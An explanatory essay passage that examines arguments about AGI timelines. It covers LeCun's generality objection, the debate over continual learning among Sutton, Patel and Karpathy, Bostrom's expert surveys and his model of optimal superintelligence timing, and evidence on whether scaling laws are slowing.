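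Level 5 is also a demanding standard. Waymo has carried passengers without a human driver since 2020, but only within limited areas. New drivers have far more crashes per mile than experienced adults. Still, teenagers learn to drive with little practice compared with the data and engineering that driverless cars have needed. This comparison is weaker evidence about LLMs, because the companies that built the first driverless services did not start from a language model.

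### "No intelligence is general"

LeCun also objects to the term AGI. He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised, and people think of it as general only because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve.

He has supported this with a calculation that treats one optic nerve as a million fibres that each carry a 1 or a 0, and a visual task as a rule that assigns yes or no to every possible pattern. There are $2^{10^6}$ patterns, and therefore $2^{2^{10^6}}$ possible rules. A brain has about $10^{14}$ connections. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, the whole brain takes $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits to describe, so brains of that size could implement at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ rules, a tiny fraction of the total.

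Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system can do everything well, but people can learn an enormous range of things, including chess and aircraft design, which evolution did not prepare them for. In addition, almost all of the rules in LeCun's calculation are random lists of answers with no pattern to learn, so failing to learn them is hardly a weakness.

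LeCun's calculation is correct, and it is a good reason not to describe AGI as a system that can solve any problem. But AGI in the ordinary sense doesn't require such a system. If human intelligence is specialised, a machine can match it without being fully general.

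## Sutton, Patel and Karpathy: models that do not learn on the job

New employees usually get better at their jobs over several months, but an LLM has the same skills after a year of use as on the day its developer released it. Researchers use the term continual learning for the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skill from experience after deployment. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy have each argued that current models lack it. This objection applies fully to office work, where LeCun's is weakest, because an accountant or an editor has to learn how a particular client likes things done.

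### What a model keeps after a conversation

An LLM's knowledge and skill are stored in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Developers stop changing the weights before they release a model. During use, only the context changes. The context is the instructions, documents and conversation that the model processes before it predicts the next token.

Context can improve a model's work quickly. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes writing essays with an LLM. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites them himself. With his version in the context, the model starts to make good suggestions, but it loses that grasp of his style when the session ends.

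Letting the weights change during use seems an obvious fix, but it causes catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network already knew. A network with two weights is enough to show why. Suppose it computes $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2, with both weights equal to 1. It now trains on a single new case, where (1, 0) should give 3. Each step changes a weight by

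$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(t - y)\,x_i$$

where $t$ is the correct answer and $\eta$ the learning rate. Since $x_2$ is 0, $w_2$ stays at 1, while $w_1$ rises to 3. The network now gets the new case right and answers 4 to the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would satisfy both cases, and training on the two together would find them, but training on the new case alone won't.

Freezing $w_1$ would protect the old answer but make the new one impossible to learn. A large network has more weights with which to fit both answers, but its facts and skills still share them. Developers avoid the problem by mixing old and new data in large training runs, which is very different from learning one lesson at a time from one employer.

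### Sutton: learning needs a goal

Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he objected to the way LLMs learn. Pretraining teaches a model to reproduce what people wrote. Nothing in this procedure makes one answer better than another, so in Sutton's view the model has no goal and no ground truth to correct itself against. He argued that predicting the next token doesn't count as a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence anything in the world.

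An agent that learns from experience can check its beliefs. It predicts what will follow an action, acts, and compares the prediction with the result. Rewards may be years away, as they are for someone starting a company, so Sutton relies on temporal difference learning, a method he helped invent. The agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how well things will turn out from its present situation $s$, and after each step to a new situation $s'$ it adjusts that estimate:

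$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $r$ is any immediate reward, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future rewards. Suppose a founder puts the chance of success at 10%, then signs a large customer and raises it to 15%. No money has arrived, so $r$ is 0, but with no discount ($\gamma = 1$) the term in brackets is 0.15 − 0.10 = +0.05. That increase reinforces whatever the founder did to win the customer, years before the company is sold.

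Patel replied that reinforcement learning now gives LLMs goals too, and that a model had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics resembles planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned. But developers also train agents to write software, and these agents run their programs and observe the results. The objection that LLMs lack goals applies to pretraining, and much less to later stages of training.

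Sutton also said that LLMs make no changes when something unexpected happens. This is true of their weights but wrong if taken literally, since GPT-6 Astra revised its notes on the ARC games as it played. Sutton's best argument for why fixed weights matter is what he calls the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any mind in it, so training in advance can never cover the particular clients, colleagues and habits that an agent will meet, and knowing these makes an experienced employee useful.

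### Patel: the saxophone student

Patel came to a similar view through his own work. By June 2025 he had spent perhaps a hundred hours building LLM tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had started out imperfect too, but they improved by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

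Patel compared teaching an LLM to a saxophone lesson in which each student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, he argued, however good the notes became. He concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models could do many subtasks but could not get better at a job by doing it.

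The analogy suits some jobs better than others. Each new student in the analogy is a beginner, but an LLM starts with a great deal of general skill. A professional saxophonist who joins a band for one night can play very well with a page of notes on which verse to repeat. Much of what a new employee learns can also be written down, such as who approves invoices or why the company dropped a supplier. The analogy works for skills that people acquire by practice and can't put into words, which may include a good deal of video editing.

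Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of METR's doubling times appear above, replied under the essay that the gap is one of degree. He argued that people on the job mostly notice whether something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He said current models were worse at judging their own work and needed far more examples, but were improving in both respects. He thought some simple extra training would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had packaged it as an easy product.

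### Karpathy: a decade of agents and a thin signal

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that it would be more accurate to speak of "the decade of agents" than to call 2025 the year of agents, as others had. In a passage Willison quotes, he said agents could not yet replace an employee or intern because they lacked intelligence, could not use computers well and could not learn continually: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He expected fixing all this to take about ten years.

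Continual learning was therefore one item on a list, and progress on some of the others has been fast. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that agents would keep improving for a long time but thought many of the obstacles looked quick to solve.

Karpathy also made a more technical criticism of reinforcement learning, which he likened to sucking supervision through a straw. A model may work on a problem for many minutes and then receive a single mark, right or wrong. In the simplest version of the method, a correct answer reinforces every step that led to it, including the mistaken ones.

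The width of the straw can be calculated. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it succeeded conveys on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. For comparison, take a page of 500 words, or about 3,000 characters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per character for a reader who can use the preceding text to guess what comes next. The page then carries about 3,000 bits.

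| Chance of success | Bits per reward | Rewards that equal one page |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 6,400 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 37,000 |

The contrast is sharper per token. An attempt of 100,000 tokens yields at most one bit, while training text of the same length, about 150 pages, would carry some 450,000 bits.

But these bits measure surprise, which is a poor guide to usefulness, as bytes were in LeCun's comparison of text and vision. Most of the information on a page concerns the author's choice of words. According to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (2026), Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argues that this is partly why reinforcement learning works so well. Training a model to match every token of an example mixes the important part with a lot of noise, while a reward indicates only whether the answer was right. An agent on the job also receives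 much more than rewards, such as error messages and a client's comments. The calculation shows that learning the details of a workplace from success and failure alone is slow, but it does not show how much a system could learn from this other feedback.

Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). A colleague's welcome message says he will build a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research (quoted in a forum thread by dmarcos, *I've joined Anthropic*, 2026). Taking the job doesn't retract his ten-year estimate, but his work now aims to shorten such timelines. His more recent remarks focus on how uneven models' abilities are. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarises him as saying that models improve fastest where a program can check the answer, but can still give a foolish answer when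 asked whether to walk to a car wash fifty metres away.

### Longer contexts and written notes

The simplest remedy leaves the weights alone and gives the model a longer context. This keeps everything word for word, including the reasons for past decisions. The cost is memory. For every token in the context, a transformer stores two sets of numbers in each layer. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model whose design is public, that comes to

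$$80 \text{ layers} \times 8 \text{ heads} \times 128 \text{ numbers} \times 2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 328 \text{ KB}$$

per token. Someone who spends 1,000 hours listening to colleagues, about six months of full-time work, hears around 12 million tokens. Storing them this way would take 3.9 terabytes, 28 times as much as the model's own weights. Newer designs need less, but a context that held a whole career would still be expensive to keep ready for every user.

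An agent can instead write notes to files and search them later. Notes are easy to make, they survive the end of a session, and people can read and correct them. But anything the agent doesn't write down is lost. Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code, which condenses long sessions into summaries, would sometimes undo an optimisation he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

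Results from 2026 show that models can do a lot with notes and saved context. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, a better way of preserving earlier reasoning removed most of Astra's failures without changing its weights. In Artificial Analysis' humanoid test, Astra succeeded at some tasks on every attempt using only its notes and code from practice. However, both tests last hours at most, and the humanoid test did not compare the results with the models' performance without practice.

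A sponsor's message on Patel's own podcast, in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, describes an agent that keeps a file of his preferences, suggests edits to rough cuts and proposes clips. Finding clips was one of the tasks on which LLMs disappointed him in 2025. The message is advertising, and Patel still reviews the agent's choices, but the arrangement fits a reader's comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* that a whole system can learn continually even if its LLM does not.

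Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's, gives an example of learning that notes could hardly replace. Some people lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. A written reminder to look down would not be enough to rebuild a skill that their brains had relied on for decades.

### Updating the weights for one user

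Weight updates could preserve such skills without filling up the context, if they did not destroy older ones. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this damage in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They trained a language model on new facts, then tested it on general questions it could answer before. Training all the weights, as is usual, cut its score on the old questions by 89%. A popular method that trains only a small set of added weights cut it by 71%. Their own method gave the model a large bank of memory entries and changed only those that the new facts used unusually heavily. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by 11%.

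That is a large improvement, but the task is narrow, and recalling facts is much easier to test than becoming a better editor. An 11% loss would also add up if it recurred with every batch of lessons.

Another method, self-distillation, is meant to preserve what a model learns from its context. The model first answers with feedback or a worked example in its context, which improves its predictions. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model makes the improved predictions without that context. Because the model learns from its own output, its weights can change less than if it had to imitate someone else's text.

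张 reports that Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said in September 2026 that both imitation training and a related form of distillation cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates for one business or task. Reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better because it barely changes the weights, but for the same reason it can add only a little new knowledge. There is therefore a tradeoff between avoiding catastrophic forgetting and overcoming the thin signal Karpathy describes. O'Neill was describing practical experience, and 张's report includes no scores.

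Sutton thinks forgetting is "totally curable". He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually, and they explain their plan in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). Each weight would have its own learning rate, which the network would also learn. Most weights would hardly change when a new example arrived, so they would preserve old knowledge. The network would also keep adding units with random weights, an idea Sutton's group calls continual backpropagation.

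The published evidence for continual backpropagation concerns a different failure, called loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn new things. In experiments that led to a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sutton's group had a network learn to tell two kinds of photograph apart, then another two, and so on through 2,000 tasks. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about what a much simpler linear model achieves. Continual backpropagation largely prevented this decline. The experiment did not measure how well the network remembered earlier tasks. Learned rates for each weight are meant to prevent forgetting, and Sutton said Oak Lab hopes to combine the two ideas in the next couple of years. Javed added that developers could not apply the method to an existing LLM and would have to train a new one from scratch.

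### Training on what users do

Developers can also collect data from many users and retrain the shared model. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, does this with its Composer model. By O'Neill's account, Cursor tests a new version every five hours and releases it only if it does better on the company's own benchmark. This avoids much of the forgetting, because each update draws on a large and varied batch of examples and a bad version never reaches users.

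The method keeps only the lessons that many users share. Javed complains that someone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 other people. Many employers would also refuse to let their confidential work train a model that their competitors use. Cursor also has the advantage that programs can be run and tested, so it can quickly tell whether a version has improved.

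The three researchers in the September discussion, O'Neill, Millidge and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, expect the interval between new models to shrink from three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour. A lesson that arrives at a random moment waits half the interval on average, so the delay is about six weeks with quarterly releases and two and a half hours with releases every five hours. Delay would then no longer be a serious objection, but the lesson might still be lost among everyone else's. Millidge also warned that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, which is why developers train a new base.

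### Does the gap put AGI far off?

In December 2025, developers were spending heavily to train models in advance on particular tools, such as web browsers and spreadsheets. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that either models would soon learn on the job, making this training pointless, or they wouldn't, meaning AGI was not imminent. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site the same month that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

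A third possibility is that a very inefficient way of learning can still be worthwhile, because a developer can train a model once and copy it millions of times, whereas a person who learns to use a spreadsheet doesn't pass that skill on to anyone else. Patel made this case in an essay published in June 2026. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he put current models at a millionth of human efficiency in learning from data during training, but argued that the results of that training are used across billions of sessions. If models also learn well enough within a long session, they may never need to update their weights on the job. Developers would train them in common skills beforehand, and they would pick up local details from context.

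That combination would probably be enough for much office work, where most of the local details are already in documents and messages. It looks less promising for work that depends on taste or physical skill, or for jobs that keep changing. A system that could do only the first kind of work would not be AGI under the economic definition. It would not meet Chollet's definition however many jobs it could do, because it would still need far more experience than a person to learn each skill.

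Patel has since shortened his timelines but has not changed his diagnosis. In June 2025 he gave even odds that an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that one could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he expected it by 2030, and possibly in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still said of GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor."

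The prospect of automated AI research changed his mind, because he thinks it could find the missing learning abilities quickly. One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had made the same argument in a comment on his 2025 essay, and gave even odds of flexible continual learning by the end of 2028. Greenblatt likewise expected AI research to be fully automated before any AI learned on the job as efficiently as the best people. If they are right, an AI can help invent continual learning without having it, so the lack of that ability today is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Sutton's views also offer little support for a late date, since he thinks LLMs are the wrong foundation but hopes for much better continual learning within a couple of years.

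Patel's new argument depends on having something to measure. He suggests testing how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, which automated researchers could run thousands of times a day. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, objects that turning a vague aim into a measure nobody can game is most of the work of making AGI. Continual learning on the job is hard to test quickly, because researchers would have to wait six months to find out whether a model learns as much in that time with an employer as a new recruit does, and then wait again after changing the method. They could replay a recording of the work at high speed, but the colleagues in a recording can't respond to what the AI does differently. Millidge included a failure to solve continual learning in his scenario for a 2036 without superintelligence, although he thought that scenario unlikely.

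## Nick Bostrom: uncertainty about dates, not a prediction of late AGI

Bostrom sometimes appears on lists of AGI skeptics, although he isn't known for arguing that current methods lack something. The reason may be a passage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) about a survey in which AI experts gave dates for human-level machine intelligence. Half of those who named a date thought it at least 90% likely to arrive by 2075. Bostrom thought a 10% chance that it would not arrive by then, or even by 2100, was too low.

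Bostrom objected to the shape of the experts' distribution. Moving ten percentage points of probability from before 2075 to after it can leave the median almost unchanged. The same book gives human-level AI a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving much sooner. He also expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, to follow human-level AI sooner than the experts expected.

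Bostrom compared humanity to children playing with a bomb. "We have little idea when the detonation will occur," he wrote, in a passage that BioEdge quotes in *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*. A year after the book, Bostrom (2015) complained in *A Difficult Topic* that people are mostly "too quick to form an opinion" about thinking machines.

### The survey of 2012 and 2013

Bostrom had run the survey with the philosopher Vincent Müller. They explain in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) that they avoided the term AGI because it was associated with one camp. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do the work of "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person. Each respondent gave the years by which they thought such a machine would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist.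 The table shows the median answers.

| Group | Replies | 10% likely | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
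| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Participants in the AGI conferences, who were committed to pursuing general AI, gave 72 of the 170 answers. The other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050, so the much-quoted median of 2040 depends a good deal on who was surveyed.

The low response rates are a bigger problem. If more than half of a group does not reply, the group's true median could be almost anything. For example, 71 of the 100 most-cited authors did not reply, and if they had all expected a date after 2100, the group's median would have been after 2100 too. Some people certainly declined because they rejected the whole subject. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and wrote that talk of imminent superintelligence "shows no understanding of the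 failure of all work in AI". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents and got three answers. Two expected earlier dates than their group's median and one expected a later date, but three answers are too few to reveal a bias.

The medians also exclude respondents who ticked "never", who were 28 of the 170 for the 90% date. Counting "never" as later than any year would push the median 90% date beyond 2075, so excluding those answers removed part of the late probability that Bostrom found missing.

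### How much the wording matters

Müller and Bostrom concede that they should perhaps have said what "most human professions" means. It could mean most occupations, or the occupations that employ most workers. They also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the dates don't account for events such as a large war.

An earlier poll got very different answers. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". The poll had a different audience and also used a more demanding standard, since a machine could do most jobs without reproducing every aspect of a mind.

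A much larger survey found a similar effect within a single population. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, and that forecast was a 50% chance by 2116. The two 50% dates are 69 years apart, even though machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

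Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied. The survey is three years old and predates reasoning models. The forecast date for a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks had moved from 2060 to 2047 in the year before the survey, so it may well have moved again since.

Müller and Bostrom had warned that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. Their own median was about 27 years ahead, and the 2047 date was 24 years ahead. They said they aimed to measure perceptions, and did not claim to have produced well-founded predictions.

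### Bostrom's statements in 2025 and 2026

Bostrom's recent remarks suggest that he expects AGI soon. In September 2025 he told the *London Standard* that the world seemed "on the track towards" AGI and that the speed of recent progress had impressed him (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). His homepage now describes the birth of superintelligence as "presumably not very far off". Neither statement gives a year or a probability, so nobody can score them as forecasts, but someone who expected AGI to be far away would be unlikely to make them.

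In his latest work on timing, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom argues that people alive today could gain from developing superintelligence fairly soon, even at considerable risk. Olle Haggstrom, who had admired Bostrom's 2014 book, reads this as a case for accelerating AI in *Full speed ahead* and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Calling Bostrom a skeptic is therefore wrong on two of the three claims that readers tend to confuse. He doesn't base his view on a missing ingredient or believe that AGI is far off. He did say that experts were overconfident, but only about one part of their distribution of AGI arrival dates.

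### A model of when superintelligence should arrive

The 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The patient may die during the operation but will die anyway without it. Because the paper gives many figures in years, readers can easily mistake it for a forecast.

The simplest version of the model has two options, to launch now or never. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would bring medicine that holds everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

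$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the assumed prize. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

A third option is to wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and falls at a steady rate $r$. If $m_0$ = 1/40 is the annual death rate before launch and $m_1$ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one, a launch after $t$ years gives a person alive today an expected

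$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

remaining years of life. The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The model looks for the $t$ that makes the total as large as possible.

Take a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The formula gives these results:

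| Wait before launch | Risk at launch | People today still alive | Expected years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 5 years | 30% | 88% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 |
| 20 years | 6% | 61% | 813 |
| Never launch | – | – | 40 |

The best wait is 9.4 years. The first year of waiting raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 55%, a relative increase of 10%, while only 2.5% of people die. After ten years, waiting another year would raise that chance by about 2.1% in relative terms, which is too little to make up for the deaths.

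If the risk starts at 20% instead, the best wait is about eight months, and at 5% the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also varies other assumptions. Valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years.

The constant death rate biases the model towards an early launch. Bostrom puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the population. In the model, 2.5% of people die every year from the start, because it spreads deaths evenly over time when most come in old age. With fewer deaths in the early years, fewer people would die waiting and the best launch date would be later.

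The model also leaves out everyone not yet born. This matters a great deal because extinction would prevent all future generations, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that counting them can justify very long delays. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says he would not argue that the paper's narrower standard is the correct one. The paper says that its analysis implies no particular policy.

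### When AGI should arrive and when it will

In a fuller version of the model, Bostrom separates the time until AGI becomes technically possible from any deliberate pause before its release. He expects safety research to move fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system. The best plan is therefore often to pause at that point for some months or a few years, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

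To calculate the pause, Bostrom tries four values for the time until AGI becomes possible: 0, 5, 10 and 20 years. Nothing in the calculation makes one of these inputs more likely than another. He also considers a decision-maker who can speed up development, but thinks the real date depends largely on technical difficulty and investment driven by competition.

A reader could accept the 9.4-year wait and still expect AGI next year, because the companies building it do not intend to wait. Someone who wants superintelligence immediately could also doubt that anyone will build it before 2060. How long people should wait affects when AGI arrives only if they act on the answer, for instance if governments agree on a pause and the pause holds.

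### Wide distributions and early dates

Bostrom's work does support one objection to near-term forecasts: nobody has good grounds for confidence in a narrow range of dates. In one survey, a change of wording shifted the answer by 69 years. Well-informed people also revise their estimates quickly, as Chollet did when he halved his in 2025. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2029 is more confident than this evidence justifies.

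The objection applies equally to late dates. A critic who is sure that AGI won't arrive before 2040 has also ruled out most of the possibilities, and needs evidence for doing so.

Forecasters reply that a wide distribution can still put a lot of weight on the next few years. Suppose two people think AGI will take somewhere between one year and a hundred. The first considers every year in that range equally likely, which gives a 4% chance of AGI within five years. The second considers every doubling of the wait equally likely, so a wait of one to two years is as probable as one of 20 to 40. This gives a 35% chance within five years.

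Uncertainty alone doesn't determine which pattern is right. The second suits someone who thinks that METR's trend and the automation of research make an early date a real possibility, but who would not be astonished if some obstacle delayed AGI for decades. A critic who finds 35% too high has to explain why the next five years are unlikely to be enough, and uncertainty about dates doesn't explain that.

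The second pattern also meets Bostrom's 2014 objection. It leaves a 15% chance that AGI is more than fifty years away, which is more than the typical expert in his survey gave to AGI arriving after 2075.

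## Has progress from scale slowed?

Forecasters who think AGI will probably arrive early assume that progress won't slow down soon. Some skeptics reply that it already has, because making models larger helps less than it used to. They may mean that models' errors in predicting text are falling more slowly, that models' abilities are improving more slowly, or that larger models trained on more data will never become AGI without some further idea. These claims need separate evidence, since abilities could improve quickly while prediction error barely falls, and a fast-improving system could still lack something AGI requires.

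### What ten times more computing buys

Researchers measure prediction error by the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss is better. For each token in a text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

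In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls along a smooth curve as models, data and computing power grow. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the advice on how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, has the best-known version of the formula:

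$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of adjustable values in the network and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, because writers can continue a sentence in more than one way. Hoffmann's team estimated $E$ = 1.69, $A$ = 406.4, $B$ = 410.7, $\alpha$ = 0.34 and $\beta$ = 0.28.

Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and the team found it best to increase $N$ and $D$ in roughly equal proportion. Ten times as much computing therefore multiplies each by about 3.2. The table starts from the team's model, Chinchilla.

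| Computing | Model size | Training tokens | Loss | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 0.247 |
| 10 times more | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.175 |
| 100 times more | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.124 |
| 1,000 times more | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.088 |

Every tenfold increase removes about 29% of the loss above the minimum, so successive drops shrink from 0.072 to 0.051 to 0.036. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the scaling law, whereas a wall would be a point where loss stopped following the curve.

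Small drops in loss may still matter, since a loss lower by 0.072 makes a 100-token passage about 1,300 times as probable. But the formula doesn't predict which new abilities, if any, come with that.

The constants are also specific to one team's data and network design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public data and public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They found the two gains mostly independent, and multiplying them gives about 44 times. However, their largest runs used about one sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's computing, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for big models. They also warn that pretraining progress could stall if developers run out of good text and AI-written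 text can't replace it.

### The skeptics' case, 2022 to 2025

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. He argued that scaling laws are observed regularities that may not last, and compared them to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, which had slowed. He also objected that predicting words well is not the same as understanding them, and cited results in which larger models had improved little at reasoning and truthfulness.

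His comparison with Moore's law shows that the curve could break, but gives no reason to expect a break at any particular size. His objection about understanding has held up better, because ability did not track loss. But this counts against his title, because abilities later improved a great deal while loss hardly changed.

The most cited evidence that scaling has reached a limit came in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o, and many users noticed little improvement. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-4.5 scores 138, compared with 129 for the last 2024 version of GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small and much cheaper reasoning model released four weeks before GPT-4.5, scores 141.

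GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o, with a loss of about 0.876 compared with about 0.90, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). But the larger model was poor value for money, because reinforcement learning had just become a cheaper way to make models more capable.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question was about whether this one route would succeed, not when AGI would arrive, though news reports often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is far off. Someone who expected a new method to produce AGI in 2029 could have given the same answer. It is also unclear whether respondents counted reasoning models,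 then about six months old, as a current approach.

Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry particular weight because he helped build the case for scaling as OpenAI's chief scientist. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and said that models generalize far worse than people. A few days later he added that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

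### OpenAI's loss figures

Outsiders could not test the claim about prediction error until late 2026, because leading companies kept their models' losses secret. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a common measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values cannot be compared with those in the Chinchilla table, because OpenAI measured loss on its own computer code.

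The record partly supports the skeptics. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss that OpenAI did not match until around GPT-5.5, more than a year later. Most of the company's progress in those years came from post-training.

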